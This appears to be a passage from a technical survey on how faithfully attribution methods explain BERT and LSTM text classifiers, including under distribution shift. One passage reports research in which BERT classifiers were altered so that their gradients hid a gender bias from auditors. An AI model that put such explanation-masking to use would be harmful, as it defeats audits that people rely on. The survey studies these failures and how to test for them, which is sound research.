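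| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among parts of the model, but it stops tracing a contribution when it reaches the feed-forward part of a layer.

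Gradient-times-input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small and much worse than both versions of LRP on all six models. No method was best on every model. The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT-base but was close to chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between model families, so a good result on one family is weak evidence about another.

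The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb form has used the subject. A model could sometimes get the grammatical number from another word, and the test would then score a faithful method lower for attributing the prediction to that word. This probably happens too rarely to explain such large gaps, but the test cannot rule it out.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues avoided that assumption by deciding in advance which words would matter. They copied examples from a dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and set the label according to a rule about those tokens, whatever the text said. They then trained a model on the original data plus these examples, which made the dataset 20% larger. The rules, or shortcuts, were of three types:

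- Single token: the token "#0" means class 0, and "#1" means class 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the class only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the class.

Two checks established that the model used the planted tokens. First, it had to correctly classify nearly all of a test set in which every text contained a shortcut, and the lowest accuracy for any model was 99.7%. Second, a model trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same test set, and it scored 50%. The ordinary words in those texts therefore did not help predict the label, so a faithful ranking should put the planted tokens at the top.

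For the two rules that involve more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also scattered single invented tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels. This kept the model from treating any text with an invented token as a special case.

They measured precision, the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens. They also measured mean rank, which is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. LIME, the only method in the comparison that doesn't use gradients, masks random sets of tokens many times and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

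The table gives precision, with mean rank in brackets. Integrated gradients explain the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 masked versions of each text.

| Model and method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, ordered | *IMDB*, single | *IMDB*, context | *IMDB*, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 0.29 (17) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) |
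| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 (16) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (105) | 0.35 (213) | 0.50 (190) |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 (2) | 0.58 (14) | 0.71 (5) | 0.99 (1) | 0.64 (109) | 0.61 (83) |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
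| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.00 (1) | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.72 (11) | 0.83 (6) | 1.00 (1) | 0.67 (118) | 0.79 (95) |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) |
| LSTM, random scores | 0.06 (11) | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) |

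A single token determined the label in each of the SST-2 texts. Gradient-times-input ranked that token first in only 29% of the texts on BERT, but in all of them on the LSTM. The LSTM has no LayerNorm, which fits the diagnosis by Ali and colleagues, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

On BERT, gradient-times-input often seems to score the decisive token as strong evidence for the wrong class. If the token came first in 29% of texts, a mean rank of 17 implies an average rank of about 24 in the rest. SST-2 texts have about 20 tokens on average, and somewhat more after BERT splits words into fragments, so when the token was not first, it was usually near the bottom, with a strongly negative score. This is an inference from the averages, but the success of the gradient norm supports it, since the norm ignores signs.

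LayerNorm may also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better. If the path runs from zero to the full sum of embeddings, every point on it is a scaled-down copy of that sum, and the first LayerNorm undoes the scaling. Integrated gradients then gives the same ranking as gradient-times-input with any number of steps, and both methods rank tokens by scores that are close to zero. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline instead of zero raised precision in most cases.

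Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. Averaging the gradient's entries instead, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the LSTM, the norm typically found only one of two planted tokens. Each model was trained only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The planted rules are also much simpler than most of what a classifier learns.

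### Gradients that training leaves open

Holding weights constant corrects errors that come from the architecture. Another weakness comes from training, which adjusts a classifier to give the right probabilities for the training texts. The usual training objective has no term for gradients, so two models can make identical predictions but have very different gradients.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) proves that the logit gradients of a softmax classifier can be changed arbitrarily without changing its output probabilities. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities the same but adds the gradient of h to the gradient of each logit, and h can be any function. Explaining the difference between two logits removes this problem because h cancels.

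Adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the training loss changes the loss by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10. A small, rapid oscillation can therefore dominate the gradient even though no accuracy test would detect it.

These constructions prove that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, and heat maps from ordinary image classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens when the logits also carry information about which inputs are typical of each class, which training does not require but may produce as a side effect. They tested the idea on image classifiers by strengthening or weakening this property during training. The unmodified network was 78.0% accurate, the strengthened one 72.2% and the weakened one 74.9%. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how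 much of its accuracy each network kept. The weakened network did worst on this test, although it had been more accurate than the strengthened one before the pixels were replaced.

Part of that result could reflect how well each network tolerates damaged images. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ran a second experiment, in which they used each network's gradients to explain the same unmodified network. The strengthened network's gradients identified the pixels that were unimportant to the unmodified network better than the unmodified network's own gradients did.

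A text classifier's gradients can also be changed with little effect on its predictions. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that their gradients were large for irrelevant words. The altered sentiment classifier made the same prediction as the original for 99% of texts. Absolute gradient-times-input ranked the first word as the most important in 99.5% of texts, up from 8.3% for the original. With integrated gradients, that share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, because the method depends on outputs along a whole path and not on the slope at one point. It rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also flattened the original model's gradients.

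In another experiment, the classifier relied on gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians by their biographies. Gradient-times-input gave gendered pronouns 15% more importance than the average token before the alteration and 56% less afterwards, so an auditor who looked only at these scores would have missed the bias. Wang and colleagues advise using several methods that differ as much as possible.

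*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier, another exists that behaves identically on the data but has arbitrarily different explanations. High test accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier's heat maps are reliable.

### What this implies for unfamiliar text

None of these experiments compared familiar with shifted data, so the following points are inferences.

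A classifier's explanations may be worse for newer reviews even if it stays accurate on them. Accuracy depends on the outputs, and the image experiments show that gradients can get worse while accuracy stays fairly high. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right about why gradients are informative, gradients should be least informative for texts unlike the training data, where the model has learned little about what is typical.

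New vocabulary may add to the error. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that the error from curvature in a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change to the input, which here is the removal of a whole embedding. If a rare fragment's embedding is twice as long as a common word's, the error can be four times as large for the same curvature.

Distribution shift may also reduce some errors. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that when a model is very confident, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so noise from training can easily dominate it. A classifier is often less confident about unfamiliar text, which would make the gradient larger and the noise relatively smaller.

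The errors from LayerNorm and attention also occur on in-distribution text. Gradient-times-input may therefore have low faithfulness on BERT even without distribution shift, and a faithfulness score that stays level on newer text can mean that the method was already close to chance.

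## Weighting attention by its gradient

Attention weights are another source of attribution scores. BERT adds a classification token to the start of every text, and the classifier uses only the last layer's output at that position. The last layer's attention weights show how much that position takes from each token. The model computes these weights anyway, so developers often display them as heat maps. In 2019 a dispute broke out over whether such heat maps explain anything. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients did well in one of the experiments from that dispute.

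### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. They used simple recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, with an attention layer on top. In one experiment, they compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance scores for the same predictions. According to a summary in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), the two did not necessarily correlate strongly. In another experiment, they found attention weights that differed from the original ones but hardly changed the prediction. If a classifier still labels a review negative after most of the weight moves from "dull" to "the", a heat map that highlights "dull" is not the only possible account of the prediction.

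Such alternatives exist because an attention layer computes a weighted average. If every position holds the number 2, the average is 2 whatever the weights are. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that the positions in an LSTM hold similar vectors, and that this limits how much the attention weights can mean.

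Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as a free number, detached from the parameters that compute it. A real network uses the same parameters for every text, so it may be unable to produce weights that were found separately for each text. They also proposed a diagnostic test, in which they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context and measured whether the weights helped it to classify. Weights from ordinary models helped more than weights from models trained to attend elsewhere. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their view as being that attention is an explanation, but not the only one.

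A token with a high attention weight may not affect the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether it does by setting the attention weights of the highest-ranked tokens to zero until the predicted class changed, which is called a decision flip. A better ranking produces a flip after fewer removals. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that rankings combining each attention weight with its gradient did better than rankings by attention alone.

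Other researchers tried to fix attention itself. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including sparse attention, guided training and scores that take the length of each token's vector into account. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about attention when gradient-based methods already exist. One reason is that gradient-times-input gives poor results for BERT.

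### A four-token example

If αᵢ is the attention weight of token i and f is the output to explain, the attention-weighted gradient is

scoreᵢ = αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ.

Suppose that a model has a single attention head whose output is the logit for "negative":

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄.

Here vᵢ is the number that the head reads from token i. The slope of z with respect to αᵢ is vᵢ, so the score is αᵢvᵢ. The table shows invented values for the review "Terrific but dull."

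| Token | Attention weight | Slope | Attention-weighted gradient | Fall in the logit after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | 0.15 | −4 | −0.60 | −0.88 |
| but | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.25 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| . | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Raw attention ranks the full stop first, although the head takes no information from it. The gradient for the full stop is 0, so the weighting removes it from the explanation and ranks "dull" first. Weighted scores can also be negative. "Terrific" has a positive attention weight, like every other token, but its weighted score of −0.60 correctly marks it as evidence against "negative".

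In this model, the scores add up to the logit, which is 1.0. A real classifier processes the head's output further, so each score is only a linear estimate of how the logit would change if the attention weight were zero.

Even in this simple model, the estimate differs from the effect of deleting a token. The gradient treats the four weights as independent, but the softmax function makes them add up to 1. Deleting the full stop frees half of the attention, so the other three weights double and the logit rises from 1 to 2. The full stop had been diluting the evidence, which its score of 0 does not show. In general, deleting token i lowers the logit by αᵢ(vᵢ − z)/(1 − αᵢ). A token therefore counts as evidence in a deletion test only if vᵢ is above the weighted average z, whereas any positive vᵢ gives it a positive score.

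In a real head, vᵢ is a vector, and the slope for αᵢ is the dot product of vᵢ with the gradient of f with respect to the head's output. The score therefore measures the contribution of αᵢvᵢ, token i's term in that output. Ali and colleagues assign the same credit at this point when they hold only the attention weights constant. Their method then propagates the credit through the lower layers to the embeddings, whereas the attention-weighted gradient assigns credit only at the layer where it is computed.

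The attention-weighted gradient could be more faithful than gradient-times-input on BERT, and the reason may be that backpropagation stops at the attention weights instead of continuing to the embeddings. BERT-base applies LayerNorm 25 times, once to the embeddings and twice in each of its twelve layers. A gradient with respect to a word embedding passes through all 25, but one with respect to an attention weight in the last layer passes through only two. This explanation is inferred from the architecture and has not been tested.

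### Choices that the formula leaves open

The formula does not specify a layer. In the last layer, only the classification token's weights affect the prediction, because the classifier ignores every other position. In earlier layers, the weights at other positions also matter, because those positions feed the layers above. Scores taken from the classification token alone in the second-to-last layer therefore miss part of that layer's effect. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) used the classification token's weights from that layer without gradients. They averaged the weights over the heads, left out special tokens and summed the weights of each word's fragments. Missing part of the effect mattered less in their case, because they used the scores only to select text for a separate classifier.

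BERT-base has twelve attention heads per layer, and the combined score depends on whether software multiplies weights by gradients before or after averaging across heads. Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in two heads, with gradients of 2 and −3. The products are 1.2 and −0.3, and their average is 0.45. If the software averages the weights and gradients first, it gets 0.35 × (−0.5) = −0.175, which has the opposite sign. Averaging the products is better because each product estimates the effect of a weight that the model uses.

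Software can also rank tokens by signed or absolute score, with the same consequences as for gradient-times-input. In the four-token example, ranking by absolute score moves "terrific" from last place to second.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combine all the layers. For each layer they multiply the attention weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. The result is a matrix A that shows how much each position takes from every other position. They start with an identity matrix R, in which each position represents only itself, and update it from the lowest layer to the highest:

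R ← R + A·R.

Suppose the last layer gives the full stop's position a credit of 0.6, and a lower layer shows this position taking 0.9 from "dull". "Dull" then receives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 through the full stop, on top of any direct credit. No score can be negative, so the method cannot mark "terrific" as evidence against the label.

### The version in the shift studies

Two studies of BERT under distribution shift tested the attention-weighted gradient, which they call "scaled attention". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested it on text from other domains, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on text from later periods. Both papers define it as attention multiplied by its gradient, but neither definition specifies which layer to use, how to combine heads, or whether scores are signed or absolute.

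The best evidence of how the shift studies computed attention is an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021). They used the classification token's attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads. They cited Jain and colleagues for this choice, although Jain and colleagues used the second-to-last layer. The shift studies therefore most likely used only the last layer, so their results do not necessarily apply to the method of Chefer and colleagues. Both teams published their code, which would help anyone trying to reproduce the scores.

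### Testing the sign

Liu and colleagues devised a test of whether scores have the right sign. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score from each input. This should lower the model's confidence in its prediction if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. Any other result counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it from the text, replacing it with a mask token, and setting its attention weight to zero.

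The table shows the share of violations on Yelp (reviews rated from one to five), AG News (news articles sorted into four topics) and VQA 2.0 (questions about images).

| Scores | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × absolute value of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

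Since attention weights are never negative, the first figure means that in 31% of Yelp reviews, removing the most-attended token made the model more confident.

The last two rows are ablations that keep only part of the gradient. Liu and colleagues take them as evidence that a method needs to identify the direction of a token's effect. But the gradient's size was at least as useful as its sign on all three datasets, and clearly more useful on AG News. Multiplying attention by the absolute gradient cannot produce a negative score, so its improvement over raw attention must come from selecting different tokens. Reducing the scores of tokens whose attention has little effect on the output therefore seems to matter about as much as adding a sign.

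The test examines only one token per input, so a method can pass it and still rank the remaining tokens badly. It also somewhat favours the attention-weighted gradient, because one of the test's three ways of removing a token is to set its attention weight to zero, and this score estimates the effect of doing that.

A bigger limitation for BERT users is that the only transformers tested were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The Yelp and AG News classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs, which process text in short windows), each with an added attention layer. The next table gives averages over all models of each kind. Its last column shows how far the transformers' confidence fell, on average, when Liu and colleagues removed between 5% and 50% of the input, starting with the highest-scoring parts.

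| Scores | Violations, other networks | Violations, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention-weighted gradient, last layer | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | not applicable | 0.212 | 0.318 |

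On the transformers, the attention-weighted gradient gave its top-ranked input the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases. It had far fewer violations than raw attention but was no better at finding the inputs that the prediction depended on. Combining all the layers improved both results. Depth may be part of the problem, because violations also increased for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added layers to the LSTMs and CNNs.

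### Results on BERT text classifiers

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested token scores on text-only transformers. They measured the average fraction of tokens they had to remove, starting with the highest-scoring, before the predicted class changed, so lower values are better. They used BERT for film reviews (SST), news (AG News) and tweets (SemEval), and two close relatives of BERT for clinical trial reports (Evidence Inference) and reading comprehension (MultiRC).

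| Scores | SST | AG News | SemEval | Evidence Inference | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Raw attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Attention-weighted gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both attention-based methods clearly beat gradient-times-input on four of the five datasets. Raw attention did better than gradient-weighted attention on three datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on MultiRC. This overall pattern is the opposite of what Serrano and Smith found on older networks.

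In their 2022 study, the same two researchers measured the fall in confidence instead of decision flips, and the attention-weighted gradient beat raw attention on every test set from the training domain, including SST. Its advantage over raw attention depends on the measure, possibly because it ranks the top few tokens well and the rest less well. The researchers removed at most half of the tokens when measuring confidence, whereas flipping a decision on SST required removing more than half on average.

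*Enjoy the Salience* also shows that the faithfulness of these scores depends on training. Chrysostomou and Aletras added a term to the training objective that penalised differences between the attention weights and the words chosen by a keyword-extraction algorithm. The attention-weighted gradient then needed fewer removals on all five datasets, with a drop from 0.57 to 0.48 on SST. The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of predictive performance, changed by at most 0.02, so classifiers that perform about equally well can differ in how faithful their attention-based explanations are.

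### What might change on unfamiliar text

In both shift studies, the attention-weighted gradient outscored the other methods in most comparisons. The architecture suggests reasons it might work better than gradient-times-input on unfamiliar text, but no one has tested them separately.

The attention-weighted gradient uses vectors that the last layer computes from normalised inputs, rather than multiplying by the embedding. The embedding's length, which may be unusually large for an unfamiliar word, therefore has less influence. The weighting can also correct misplaced attention. If the model attends to punctuation in an unfamiliar review but the punctuation does not affect the output, the gradient removes that attention from the explanation.

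Zhao and colleagues looked for reasons in the highlighted words. On a collection of fact-checked stories, frequent words in the rationales included "web", "site" and "published" for the training period, and "video", "social" and "post" for the latest one. They concluded that the method picks up changes in how misinformation spreads. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because randomly chosen words would also change if the stories' vocabulary changed. On later stories from the same collection, the method's scores in one of the two faithfulness tests fell to about the level of random selection.

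Attention-weighted gradients can also be wrong, because by the last layer each position contains information from other tokens. If the full stop's position contains most of the information about "dull", the attention-weighted gradient will credit the full stop. Jain and colleagues call heat maps over the original tokens misleading for this reason. A new word such as "covidiot" could make the problem worse, since the lower layers have to combine its fragments and may store the result at a neighbouring position. Adding up the fragments' scores helps only if the information stays within the word. It is an open question whether BERT mixes information between positions more on unfamiliar text.

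The last layer's attention can also miss information that the classification token collected in earlier layers. BERT adds each layer's input to the output of its attention heads, so the token's position keeps much of what it collected earlier. If it picks up "4/10" in the eighth layer, the last layer's gradient for "4/10" may be near zero even though the prediction depends on it. If unfamiliar text changes the layer where the model gathers evidence, last-layer scores will become more or less faithful even though the model itself hasn't changed. The method of Chefer and colleagues is less prone to this error because it includes every layer.

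Saturation also affects the attention-weighted gradient, because redundant clues such as "dull" and "4/10" can reduce the gradients for both attention weights to zero.

The words that Bastings and colleagues planted would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could train BERT on older reviews in which "#0" always indicates class 0, then insert "#0" into reviews from a later year. If the classifier still followed the rule, any drop in the method's precision would be an error in the explanation. Neither shift study included such a test.

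## Measuring faithfulness by removing tokens

Both shift studies measured faithfulness with two tests that remove tokens and record how the classifier's confidence changes. The sufficiency test keeps only the rationale, meaning the tokens with the highest scores. The comprehensiveness test removes the rationale and keeps the rest. If "dull" and "4/10" produced the prediction "negative", the classifier should stay confident when given only those tokens and lose confidence when given only the rest.

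### The formulas

Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the full text x. For the same class, let p(R) be the probability when the input contains only the rationale R, p(x∖R) the probability when the rationale is missing, and p(∅) the probability for an empty input. The raw scores are

sufficiency(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

comprehensiveness(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R)).

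Neither formula uses the correct label, so both tests work on new text that nobody has labelled yet.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced this pair of tests and defined both scores as plain differences in probability, with lower sufficiency being better. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows this version. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, and counts negative differences as zero. Papers still use both versions, so readers have to check whether higher or lower sufficiency is better before comparing numbers.

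Raw scores also depend on what the classifier predicts when it has no text at all. Carton and colleagues trained a classifier to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it predicted "no attack" for an empty input. For one harmless comment, in which the human annotator had highlighted nothing, the empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues divide by the null difference, which is how far confidence falls when the whole text disappears:

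null difference = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency(R) − sufficiency(∅)) / null difference

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness(R) / null difference.

They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1. A normalized sufficiency of 0 means that the rationale supports the prediction no better than an empty input does, and 1 means that it supports the prediction as well as the full text does. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than an empty input.

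The table applies the formulas to two invented texts, one from the training period and one from shifted data.

| | Training-period text | Shifted text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Confidence on an empty input | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Null difference | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Raw sufficiency | 0.80 | 0.90 |
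| Normalized sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Raw comprehensiveness | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For the training-period text, sufficiency(∅) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so normalized sufficiency is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. Normalized comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

On the shifted text, raw comprehensiveness falls by more than half, mostly because the classifier starts out less confident. The normalized score rises because 0.15 is three quarters of the 0.20 that the whole text contributes. Raw sufficiency rises, while normalized sufficiency falls. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether faithfulness appears to improve or decline on newer text.

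Normalized scores are less reliable when confidence is low. If the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.45 and an empty input 0.40, the null difference is 0.05, and a change of 0.01 in any of the other probabilities changes the score by 0.20. If the empty input's probability is at least as high as the text's, the null difference is zero and the formulas are undefined, so the software needs a rule for these cases. This is most likely to happen with the class that the classifier predicts by default.

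The two tests can give conflicting results for the same rationale. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the annotator highlighted only one. Sufficiency was 1.0, because the highlighted insult alone was enough for the classifier. Comprehensiveness was 0.001, because removing the highlighted insult left the other one in the comment. In a review that contains both "dull" and "4/10", a rationale with only one of them can get the same pair of scores.

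Raw scores are not comparable between models either. On five of six datasets, human rationales had lower raw sufficiency for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, than for logistic regression or a random forest, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three.

### Averaging over rationale lengths

The scores also depend on how many tokens count as the rationale. Both shift studies compute them for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and report the simple average, which they call the "area over the perturbation curve". DeYoung and colleagues used five lengths, from 1% to 50%.

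A method whose normalized comprehensiveness at the four lengths is 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 has an average of 0.50. A method that scores 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55 has the same average but is much better at finding the few most important tokens. For a heat map that highlights only a few words, the score at 2% or 10% is more informative than the average.

Text length also affects the average. Two percent of a 300-token review is six tokens, but 2% of an 18-token sentence, the average length in the SST film reviews, is less than half a token, so whether the rationale contains any tokens depends on the rounding rule. If newer reviews are longer than the training reviews, the shortest rationale grows from one token to several, and the average can change for that reason alone.

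Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, found that both scores generally rise with rationale length. The share of cases in which a real attribution method scored higher than random attributions tended to fall with length, because a long random rationale often contains enough evidence too. The 50% rationale therefore tends to add the largest score to the average, even though that score is the least informative about the method.

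### Comparing with random tokens

Random tokens rarely score zero, because a random half of a review usually contains some of the evidence. Counting negative differences as zero raises the scores further. For example, if removing unimportant words raises confidence by 0.10 as often as it lowers it by 0.10, the average change is zero, but the average comprehensiveness is 0.05.

Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed random tokens as a yardstick after finding that scores on other domains were often higher than on the training domain, even for random tokens. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a ratio:

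random-baseline ratio = score of the method / score of random tokens.

A ratio of 1.0 means the method does no better than chance, and a lower ratio means it does worse. Suppose random tokens get a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.35 on the training-period text in the example and 0.60 on the shifted text. The method's score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but its ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.25.

The ratio has a ceiling because no normalized score can exceed 1. The highest possible ratio is 2.9 when the random score is 0.35 and 1.7 when it is 0.60, so even a perfect method's ratio would fall as the random score rises. Reporting the random score next to the ratio lets readers see how much of a change comes from the denominator.

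For a single text, the comprehensiveness ratio does not depend on the empty input, because the null difference cancels. The sufficiency ratio does depend on it. As long as neither rationale makes the classifier more confident than the full text does, the ratio is

(p(R) − p(∅)) / (p(random) − p(∅)).

A sufficiency ratio can double because of how the classifier responds to an empty input. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.70 for the rationale and 0.55 for random tokens. If it gives 0.40 for an empty input, the ratio is 0.30/0.15 = 2.0. If it gives 0.50, the ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4.0. Chrysostomou and Aletras represent the empty input by embeddings of zeros, which do not occur in ordinary training.

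### The shift that the test creates

The same problem affects every text with missing tokens. The highest-ranked 20% of tokens in "A terrific cast, a dull plot, 4/10" might be "dull" and "4". If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data contains no review made up of only those two tokens. The test therefore adds its own distribution shift to any already in the data.

Sufficiency creates the larger shift. At the four rationale lengths, it removes 98%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the text, while comprehensiveness removes 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. BERT was pretrained to predict words hidden by mask tokens. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and that a model is likely to forget what the mask token means while it learns a classification task.

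*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the source of the standard criticism of removal tests. When removing important features lowers accuracy, the test cannot distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this complaint in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when someone replaces tokens and a trained model's prediction changes, the replacement unambiguously caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model from the one being explained.

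Hase and colleagues still think these tests mislead, but for a different reason. People expect a word's importance score to reflect how the model learned from data to use that word as evidence. On inputs unlike anything in the training data, the output also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings the developer chose, so the score partly measures those things. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey.

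They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that labels the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared as an input in the classifier's training data. Suppose that two training runs both give "good" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other gives it 0.70. The comprehensiveness of "good" is then 0.65 in one run and 0.25 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

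The two positions are compatible. The scores show how a classifier will cope with truncated or damaged text, but they may not show what it used to classify the full review, because it may process a fragment differently. Hase and colleagues' argument depends on an assumption about what people expect from an explanation, but the assumption is reasonable and matches the definition of faithfulness that most researchers use.

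Testing one fixed classifier on two periods keeps its random starting point the same, which removes one source of variation, but the artefact may still differ in size between the periods. If the classifier is already unsure about a newer review, removing almost any words may change its prediction, which would raise comprehensiveness for both good and random rationales.

### Ways to remove a token

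Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens, using ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and decided whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The researchers removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the classifier.

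| Way to remove a token | What the classifier receives | Accuracy of ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | the text in its original positions, with no attention to removed tokens | among the best two |
| Mask token | a mask token in each gap | among the best two |
| Deletion | a shorter text | up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero embedding | a list of zeros in each gap | up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
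| Averaging over substitutes | many complete texts, with gaps filled by a language model | often more than 10 points below the best |

On SNLI, the better of the two leading methods beat the third-best by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for any classifier without special training.

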